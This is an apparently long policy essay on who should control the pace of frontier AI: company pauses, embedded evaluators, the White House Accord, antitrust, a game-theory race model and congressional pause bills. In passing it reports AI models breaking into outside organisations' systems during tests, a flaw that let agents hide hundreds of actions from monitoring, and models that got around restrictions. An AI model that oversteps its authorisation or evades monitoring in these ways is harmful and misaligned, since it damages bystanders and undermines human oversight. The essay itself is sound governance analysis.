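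These pauses partly support letting companies decide, because companies have the models and the people who understand them. In his November essay, Amodei argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. Companies can also act at once. In September, without waiting for a law, Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, who had started work by the end of November.

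A company may know more than anyone else about its models and still miss what they are doing, or keep quiet about it. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

Amodei also argues that rivals copy good practice, which he calls a "race to the top". There is some evidence for this, since other companies adopted safety policies after Anthropic did, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to evaluators. He concedes that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi thinks the benefit doesn't justify the speed-up if the best practices are still far from good enough. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice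 to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much it matters. Not every company has copied the pauses. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post offers a calculation to explain why Anthropic doesn't stop, even if Amodei thinks the danger is so great. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops the technology quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. If the rival will carry on regardless, Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping. But a rival who trusts itself more than Anthropic can make the same calculation, so both continue, even if both would prefer that everyone stopped. Amodei says only a law can ensure that all companies comply, and he has outlined one.

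### Altman and Brockman's limit on superintelligence

OpenAI published a statement on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, because humans could lose control of even a system that did what its makers intended. The limits could rise in stages, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

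The first stage would mainly test whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. This test could be hard to pass. Developers now monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, but Brockman expects this to become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without showing it. Enforcing the rule strictly could stop progress for a long time.

OpenAI does not say who would enforce it, and the statement contains no numerical limit, timetable or penalty for a company that goes too far. The proposed measure, perplexity, is not ready to be a common standard. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, commented that OpenAI had found a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

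OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and asks every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment. This commitment will have little effect until somebody defines what counts as surrendering control. OpenAI will also publish its perplexity results over time, although they are commercially sensitive.

OpenAI had been clearer earlier in the year about who should decide. In June it argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In September, it wanted governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Altman and Brockman may have meant their limits to fit into such a system, but if so, they did not specify who would decide.

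### Whether anyone can check a company's pause

The software blog Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the delayed run or will see the run begin. Anthropic will decide whether it has made enough progress by January, using a standard that others can't apply. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be about to spend its time and computing power on post-training anyway, in which case the gap between runs would be part of a normal cycle.

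Another commenter replies that Amodei has stated the delay so publicly that an employee would probably expose a deception. The threat of exposure is weaker if the company interprets a vague condition for restarting in its own favor, because an employee who thought it had restarted too early would have no broken promise to report.

Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus on 26 October, five weeks before the essay. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), the company told investors it had put off pretraining for more than a month to protect its weights and other intellectual property from theft. It listed such delays among the risks to its business, since they could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. The essay gave better alignment as a second main reason for the delay.

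Tech Trenches argues that the same fact was presented to two audiences, as a risk before the share sale and as leadership afterwards. The earlier disclosure makes the essay look less like a new sacrifice. But it is also the best evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, as the blog concedes.

Other details in the prospectus show how hard a longer pause would be. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, and the company has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers whatever happens to its business. Anthropic can start one training run six weeks late without much harm. If it released nothing new for a year, it would still have to pay for the computers while its best-selling models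 went out of date.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down much alone. The company accepts embedded evaluators but wants the rest of the slowdown to apply to the whole industry. In his reading, its central business plan is recursive self-improvement, and it expects to lose to its rivals without it. Amodei says he opposes only the full version, in which no people take part. That is compatible with the plan in principle, but in practice much depends on what Anthropic counts as the full version. The founders will mostly decide that, since they keep control through a special share and, together with the employees, can overrule the trust that helps govern the company.

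Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to an AP report carried by WPXI. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day because Anthropic was joining a major stock index, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

### Whether the slowdown is large enough

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial". The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that it will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports this as the median estimate from the group's model and thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and Anthropic can use what its researchers learn when the run begins.

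Both descriptions could be right, because six weeks is a long time for a company whose rivals are a few months behind but a short time for researchers who need years to learn how to control a superintelligence. Lifland believes that many years are necessary and that America's lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks the two countries would have to agree on a slowdown. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate. If the talks failed, he would want the country to resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

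He thinks more highly of Anthropic's rule that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. In the group's model, if the company kept to the rule throughout the period when AI was taking over AI research, the full automation of that research would be delayed by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A 60-to-90-day wait, which Amodei wants Congress to require, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and they come from people who want a longer pause. Still, they are a reason to judge a company's pause by which work stops as well as by how long it lasts.

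The 14-day rule has the same weakness as the pretraining delay. Anthropic exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and decides for itself what belongs in those categories. Tech Trenches notes that the essay suggests an evaluator could judge such cases, but that it does not say anyone will check compliance with the 14 days or publish a record of it.

### What embedded evaluators can see and do

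An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor with employee-like access to an AI company. In Amodei's September plan, evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. For example, they could see whether a training run had started early, which would address part of the complaint about Anthropic's delay.

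METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had this kind of access to OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot project and found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers said on 22 October that they had not verified the patches.

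The evaluators also see less than "employee-like access" suggests. thezvi writes that the companies have given them some access but not all they promised, because full access would expose intellectual property and is expensive and inconvenient. The evaluators may also know more than they can publish, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report showed, so the public has to take their conclusions partly on trust.

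Amodei's description of the evaluators' job does not include the power to stop a training run. Evaluators can warn managers and report what they find, which may embarrass a company into stopping, but the company decides. Amodei would instead let the government block a model. Lifland agrees because he does not trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work in the public interest, although he expects disputed judgements and "many huge problems".

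In July 2026, before OpenAI or Anthropic had announced any of that year's training halts, experts working at AI companies asked the government in an open letter to act. They had the inside knowledge that makes it attractive to let companies decide, but they still wanted a public authority to step in. Like the petitions of 2023, the letter does not show how many of their colleagues disagreed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, went further and resigned, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives".

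## The White House Accord and the case for competition

President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed a one-page safety accord on 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI models broke into several organisations' systems. The accord commits each company to police itself and does not limit how fast it can develop AI.

### What the companies signed

The signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence included Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI. That day, Trump also ordered the federal government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", so the accord covers today's frontier models as well as superintelligence in the usual sense.

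Each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensure they do not break into computer systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, as will an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure staff fix any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method.

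The auditor must assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company with weak controls could pass such an audit if those controls worked as designed. Nobody outside the company has to judge whether a model is safe enough to train or sell, and none of the four layers specifies when work must stop. The board committee could presumably press for a halt, but its members are directors of the company that would lose money by stopping.

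Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duty (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to the text, it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law later. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei stressed to journalists that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

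### The case for leaving the pace to companies

Many people who want companies to set the pace simply doubt that anyone else could do it better, and not all of them trust the companies' chief executives. To set the pace, a public body would need to know how dangerous the next models will be, how much good they will do and how fast defences against them will improve. Much of this information does not exist until people build and use the models. Koopman and Frazier (2026), of the Abundance Institute, an American policy group, similarly argue that nobody can design institutions for a technology they have frozen.

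The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applies a similar argument to the summer's break-ins, which Senator Bernie Sanders had cited in a letter asking Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause. Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, replies that the incidents at Anthropic and Meta were mistakes by testers. The tests were meant to run without internet access, but the models had it by accident and treated real systems as part of the exercise. He concedes that the break-in at Hugging Face was a stronger case of lost control, and concludes that companies should build better test environments. But a company's failure to set up a test properly is also a reason for caution, even if its model did nothing unusual.

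Londoño also argues that a pause would help attackers. A well-staffed group can make up for a weaker model with more labour, so defenders need the best models to stay ahead, and a pause would give attackers time to catch up. This is a real drawback, but defenders could keep using existing models, and a pause that bound every developer would also stop attackers' models from improving beyond that level.

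Londoño cares about AI's benefits too. Sanders' letter also mentioned a Stanford team that had used AI to help create new viruses. Londoño points out that these viruses attack bacteria, including some that had become resistant to a natural virus, so they might help treat infections that drugs no longer cure. Both men are right about what the technology can do, since the skills that produce such a treatment might also help somebody design a weapon.

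Another argument is that companies already have commercial reasons to make their products safe. Huang said at the signing that "safety is how trust is earned". A hospital will not buy an AI agent that might break into other hospitals' systems, and a company whose product does damage can expect lawsuits. Zuckerberg wrote that the new controls and audits should give people more confidence that each lab's technology will work as intended. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra fits this account, because few customers would want a model that goes beyond what it is authorised to do.

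The Trump administration's most important argument is rivalry with other countries. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with Trump's statement that achieving unchallenged technological dominance is a "national security imperative" for the United States. When American executives called for a slowdown this September, he wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China".

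Most of these people want some rules. Huddleston (2026) argues in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, also for Cato, that there are better ways to balance the risks than shutting down innovation. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* favours guardrails for the largest frontier models, autonomous systems with internet access and AI tools connected to biological laboratories. It accepts that governments may regulate demonstrated risks but opposes letting them stop the whole field.

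### Bystanders, liability and the cost of slowing alone

Customers can discipline a company best when they are the ones its product harms. Hugging Face was not taking part in OpenAI's test when the agents broke in, and choosing a different AI supplier would not have protected it. Lawmakers behind three state laws warn in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) that much of the country's digital infrastructure is at risk if researchers cannot stop models from going rogue. People who buy nothing from AI companies also depend on that infrastructure.

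Liability protects bystanders better, because they can sue a company without being its customers. It works less well, as Dean Ball accepted, when the damage exceeds what the company owns. For example, a hypothetical company worth $1 trillion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $20 trillion of damage, which a $5 billion safeguard would remove. The expected damage is $20 billion, so the safeguard is well worth buying. But the company can lose no more than $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and it will not buy the safeguard if it considers only its own losses. Compulsory insurance could reduce this gap but not close it, since no insurer could pay $20 trillion either.

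A cautious company also loses ground to the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework that could slow development. The blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026) supports the petition and expresses particular concern that competition and the need to pay off debts are driving the two leading companies.

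The US government met the same problem in June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everybody, and the company noted that others could already reproduce the vulnerability in rival systems. The order therefore withdrew the models without removing the danger. It also shows that an administration that praises self-policing will sometimes overrule a company.

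### Why rivals may not simply agree to slow down

If no company can slow down alone, the leading companies might agree to do it together, but competition law could make such an agreement illegal. Courts and regulators are suspicious of rivals who agree to produce less, because customers usually end up with worse products or higher prices. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, argued in comments on a government inquiry this year that the central question is whether a collaboration is likely to harm consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. By that test, companies could probably share methods for securing their test environments, but an agreement to delay better models would be much harder to defend because delay is its purpose.

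Good intentions might not be enough of a defence for AI companies that agreed among themselves to develop models more slowly. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable and left it to Congress to make exceptions. The AI companies would have to explain why their case was different.

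Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI) in September, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would delay improvements to the subscriptions the plaintiffs pay for. The companies' leaders have publicly supported a slower pace, but that alone does not amount to an agreement.

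OpenAI raised competition law with Congress in September. Altman thinks safety work need not wait for an exemption from that law, and he is right about much of it. A company can secure its own data centres, admit outside evaluators and hold back a dangerous model without asking a rival. It needs an agreement with rivals mainly for the most expensive step, which is to hold off training its next model while they do the same. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes its own structure for safety talks.

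In the White House Accord, the companies promise to meet regularly and set safety standards, but the Accord is voluntary and cannot exempt them from competition law. A statute ordering all of them to slow down could exempt them, because they would be obeying the law and not making a private deal.

### Whether the leading companies would write the rules for themselves

Some critics think a public rule would protect the leading companies even better than a private deal. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's proposals would burden new companies with costs that only rich, established ones could afford. It also doubts the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine reports that part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president,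 Amodei's sister. Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. These ties are a good reason to let someone other than the companies choose and pay evaluators, but they do not show that evaluation is unnecessary.

The Daily Wire compares a pause to the "License Raj", the permit system through which India controlled its industry for decades. Large firms hired lawyers and made friends in government, while small firms stayed small, so a permit became an advantage over competitors. Dickinson argues in a law article that new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, repeatedly provoke wonder, then fear, then laws that entrench established companies.

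Smaller AI companies fear the same result. David Bellamy works at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, which estimates that its own model is about six months behind the best ones. He told NPR that in an industry-wide freeze, "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, objected in particular to a slowdown that the leading laboratories coordinate privately.

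Whether Bellamy is right depends on what the pause covers. If it stops all training for six months, his institute will still be six months behind when it ends. If it stops only the training of models more capable than today's best, his institute can keep working and might catch up. The leaders would lose most of their advantage under the second kind of pause, though they could still use the time to sign up customers. A law could also exempt small developers from most of the paperwork, which would address part of the comparison with India.

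The critics have interests too. Cohere and Bellamy's institute compete with the leaders, and Nvidia sells chips to companies that race each other. Karpf, who considers an unrestrained commercial race the worst possible arrangement, points out that Anthropic is winning it. That gives Amodei a motive to freeze the race, but he would also do well if nobody intervened. Karpf concludes that Amodei should have less power over the pace, which still allows for a slowdown controlled by somebody else. A rule can benefit a large company and still be necessary, so lawmakers have to examine what the rule does as well as who asked for it.

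### A model of the race between two states

A law pausing AI development at every American company would leave foreign companies free to continue. The usual argument is that two rival states therefore have to keep racing, even if both expect the race to end badly. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to test whether that follows in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026).

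The model has two states that want superintelligence, and each must choose to race or pause. A state that wins the race safely gets a payoff of 1. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, so W = 1 means the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both states suffer a loss of C. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses develops the technology more slowly, but there is no such risk if it wins.

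The formulas can be applied to two equally capable states, with W = 1 and low uncertainty about the technology (0.1 on the paper's scale). If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so its expected payoff is 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racing state's chance of winning rises to 82%, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C). The table gives one state's expected payoff in each case.

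| Loss from a catastrophe (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

In the first row, both states race and each gets 0.28, although each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that opponents of a moratorium have in mind. In the second row, neither state gains by breaking a moratorium that the other keeps, but each would rather race than be the only one to pause, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. In the last row, a catastrophe is so bad that each state prefers to pause even if its rival races.

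A state's best choice changes at two values of C. It should pause if its rival pauses once

*C ≥ (W ÷ risk) × (1 − e^(−risk ÷ uncertainty)) × (rival's chance of winning) − 1*

where the risk is the 15% chance of catastrophe and the rival's chance is the one it has when both states make the same choice. With the numbers above this gives (1 ÷ 0.15) × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. A similar formula shows that the state should pause even against a racing rival once C reaches about 8.9.

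A moratorium is harder to keep if one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, and C is 3, as in the second row. The leader should pause regardless of what its rival does, because it will probably win without taking the risk of racing. The other state should race, because racing is its only good chance of winning.

### Which inputs experts dispute

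The 15% risk is one of the most disputed numbers in the model. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. But the median estimate of extinction was 5%, and no survey produced the 15% figure directly. In the model, a racing state's risk also determines how much speed it gains. If the risk changes but the speed advantage doesn't, the first threshold rises from 1.6 to about 6.8 at a risk of 5%, and to almost 390 at 0.1%. A government that believed the sceptics would therefore need to consider a catastrophe hundreds of times as bad as a safe win is good. Many people would say human extinction is at least that bad, but that is a value judgement, as is any choice of C.

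Experts also dispute how much the winner would gain. If W is 0.5 instead of 1, because the loser shares in new medicines and wealth, the first threshold falls from 1.6 to about 0.3. The formulas also depend on the size of America's lead over China and the difficulty of building a superintelligence, and nobody can measure either precisely.

The assumption that a pause removes all danger is generous. In the model, a state that pauses still builds a superintelligence if it wins, and its extra care always makes the system safe. If researchers never learn how to control a superintelligence, the 0.50 for a joint pause is too high. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that their states choose only once, whereas real governments could watch each other and change course. They add that a moratorium might fail because neither side can verify that the other is keeping it.

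The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. It argues that governments increasingly believe losing control of AI would do serious harm, but the government actions it cites date from 2023 and 2024. Trump's 2025 plan for dominance suggests that his administration saw at least as much to gain from winning as to fear from an accident. The model refutes the claim that racing is always in a state's interest, but it cannot show which row of the table applies to the United States and China.

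### China and the offer to talk

Opponents of a slowdown have some evidence that China would carry on. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, announced a plan to develop superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues recount that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cited this plan to argue that a ban in one country would give China an enormous advantage. Fudan University in Shanghai published an account of an Anthropic proposal for a joint pause, and the account described the company's reasoning against stopping alone as pragmatic, reasoning that also applies to countries.

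The Chinese government has at least agreed to talk. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Reuters, while Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. Neither the channel nor the dialogue obliges anyone to slow down. But if each government would pause as long as it trusted the other to do the same, as in the second row of the table, talks could make a moratorium possible without changing what either side wants.

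Susan Rice, who signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence, would go much further. She wants to negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until both governments can ensure that leading AI will not escape human control. NPR quotes her as saying that America should aim to win the race "provided that the race can be won safely". According to Lawfare, "AI 2040", a plan by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, calls for the two countries to be extremely open with each other about their AI research, so that neither races for fear of what the other is secretly doing.

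Both plans depend on each government being able to check on the other. The Australian Institute of International Affairs argues that a pause is unworkable because outsiders cannot verify how capable a frontier model is, and it wants governments to control the most dangerous uses of AI instead. But inspectors might not need to measure capability if they could count chips and monitor data centres, as the draft treaty of 2025 proposes.

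Amodei's plan for a slowdown also includes strict limits on exports of AI chips, Homeland Security Newswire reports. He wants democratic countries to coordinate first and seek a global agreement later. If the limits widened America's lead over China, the United States could pause for longer without falling behind. In the model, though, a wider gap gives the trailing state more reason to race, so the limits could make China less willing to accept a pause.

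## The pause bills in Congress and the voters' claim to decide

Congress could order every AI company in the United States to slow down at once, and in 2026 some of its members asked it to. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a moratorium on new data centres in March. On 23 September, he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the most far-reaching bill. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an outline for a much milder law in November. The three proposals put different people in charge, only some of whom answer to voters.

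### The Sanders and Casar bill

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, proposes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI generally. The pause would last until a new federal regulator was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

The ban's scope depends on how the law defines superintelligence. The summary's definition covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The sponsors' announcement, carried in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A model that only matched people at a few hundred office tasks might meet the first definition but not the second.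 Neither definition specifies whether AI is to be compared with an average person or the best expert in each field. Both also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, regardless of how it performs on other tasks.

Casar told reporters that the bill's other prohibitions include recursive self-improvement, models that can help design nuclear or biological weapons, and models that try to deceive people or escape their oversight, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," he said. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. This objection to the drafting is fair, because Sanders and Casar cite existing models that got around restrictions and hacked into computers as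 evidence of danger. They answer that officials would supervise the removal of such abilities, but developers don't yet know how to remove them reliably.

Those officials would work for a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. A company building advanced AI would need a federal charter and would have to give the department full access to its systems, staff and facilities. It would also need approval before releasing an advanced model. Anyone who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, while a company could lose its charter and have to hand over its technology for destruction. Sanders said he had modelled the penalties on those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

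Scripps News reports that the pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. That condition is easier to check than "broad scientific consensus", but it would give a great deal of power to the president, who nominates the head of a cabinet department. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly appointing people who would write weak rules. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If Congress somehow passed the bill during his term, his appointees would decide when the pause ended, but the ban on superintelligence would stay in force until Congress repealed it.

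### The limit on training compute

The pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). This technical threshold determines which companies would have to pause.

OpenAI has never disclosed how much computation it used for GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the proposed limit. The bill would therefore cover the kind of model that companies were already selling three and a half years before its introduction, and the leading developers have since used far more computation. But DeepSeek's V3 model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and would fall below the limit, although it came out later and outperformed the original GPT-4 on many standard tests.

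Like the cap in the 2025 draft treaty, a fixed limit weakens as algorithms improve. At the rate the treaty's drafters reported, a developer who needs 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model today could, within three years, train an equally capable one while staying well under the limit.

Lawmakers can decide that models above a certain level of danger should wait, but they need experts to say which number corresponds to that level and when that number is out of date. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, sets its limit ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, which GPT-4 would not reach. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises legislation, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it. This lets specialists update the rule while elected members keep the final say. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10²⁵ operations,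 as a sign that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk, and allows the European Commission to change the figure, which is faster but moves the decision further from voters.

### Two other designs

The data-centre bill, which Sanders introduced in the Senate with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as his partner in the House, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres, without trying to define dangerous AI. The ban would last until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

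Congress would thus control both the start and the end of the moratorium, and construction would stay frozen if its members could not agree. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so 41 senators could keep the moratorium in place. The burden of proof would fall on those who wanted to build. But companies could still train models in their existing data centres and develop better algorithms without building more.

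The bill also addresses much more than losing control of AI. The findings in the text published by the U.S. Congress cite plans to replace at least 600,000 Amazon warehouse workers with robots and Bill Gates's prediction that humans "won’t be needed for most things". A senator worried only about jobs and one worried only about extinction could both vote for the moratorium, but they might later disagree about which law was good enough to end it.

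Amodei rejects a general pause and wants Congress to pass a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit them to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would set speed limits to keep recursive self-improvement from ever becoming complete, and would control how fast frontier models advance. The government could block a model that failed independent tests. States could go further than the federal law in most areas, and complying with it would not protect companies from lawsuits. These are real concessions from the head of an AI company, since companies often lobby for a single federal law to replace stricter state ones.

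Amodei's outline still leaves the hardest judgement to somebody else. thezvi, who supports independent audits of risk assessments, asks who would do the auditing, decide what the reports must contain and judge whether they were good enough. He also doubts that Congress could write a requirement that a determined company would find hard to evade. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy California's AI law and another that it actually uses. An agency that set the pass mark for the tests would be making a value judgement about acceptable risk, even if it presented the number as a technical standard.

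The table shows who would handle each task under the three designs.

| Task | Sanders and Casar bill | Data-centre bill | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish the facts | The new department, advised by scientists | Nobody in particular | Companies, checked by auditors and embedded evaluators |
| Judge the acceptable risk | Congress for superintelligence, the department for other advanced AI | Congress | Congress, or an agency that sets the pass mark |
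| Order the pause | Congress, for the whole field | Congress, for construction | The government, for one model at a time |
| Enforce it | The department and the courts | The federal government | The government |
| End it | The department, by finishing its rules | Congress, by passing a new law | Presumably the government, once the model passes |

Sanders presents both of his bills as ways to take decisions from a few company owners and return them to the public. The data-centre bill does this more fully because elected members would keep every important decision, while the superintelligence bill would pass most of those decisions to a department after the first vote.

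### The argument from consent

Supporters of a democratic decision argue that AI companies should get consent from the people they put at risk, just as a surgeon must get a patient's consent to the risks of an operation despite knowing far more about it. The companies' models could harm millions of people who have never bought anything from them. Nobody can ask eight billion people individually, so the closest substitute is a decision by representatives whom those people can vote out.

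Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, makes this claim on behalf of people throughout the world as well as Americans. Casar adds that the billionaires developing the technology admit it "puts countless lives at risk". The admission strengthens his argument, because a company that denied the danger could say the public had nothing to consent to.

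AI companies have become more open about their decisions, and Amodei argues that publishing detailed risk analyses helps society oversee them. It does help, since people cannot consent to a danger they have never heard of. But a chemical plant that publishes its estimated chance of an explosion has informed its neighbours without getting their permission, which requires that they, or someone acting for them, could have refused. Similarly, when Anthropic announced that it would delay a training run, the public learned of the decision but had no part in it and could not have demanded a longer delay.

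Taken literally, the rule about consent would forbid almost everything, including driving, because every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them. Societies deal with this by setting driving rules through a process in which pedestrians also vote, then letting people drive within those rules. The argument therefore supports public authority over AI, which the public might well use to let development continue.

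A pause also imposes risks on people who have not agreed to them. If AI would have led to a cure for a disease, some patients will die because of the delay. A vote cannot satisfy both those patients and the people who fear a catastrophe, but it can give them an equal say, which a company's board does not owe to either group.

### Objections to letting voters decide

Most voters cannot judge whether a model's safeguards work, but Sanders doesn't think they need to. "It doesn’t take a genius to say, ‘slow it down,’" he told AP, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). He is right that people need no training to decide how much danger they are willing to accept. Whether slowing down would reduce the danger, however, is a factual question that depends partly on what foreign developers would do in the meantime.

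The sponsors meet this objection by promising that "the most knowledgeable scientists in our country" would develop the safety rules. That would bring in needed expertise, but it could also give scientists a decision that the sponsors claim for the public. If the new department approved a model with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that killed thousands, someone outside Congress would have decided that this risk was acceptable. The residents' board in Cambridge avoided this problem in 1976 by letting laypeople judge the scientists' case. A draft law from June 2026 offers another way. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms that the law would define. Elected members would then have to vote on the standard, unless they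 defined it as whatever an agency decides.

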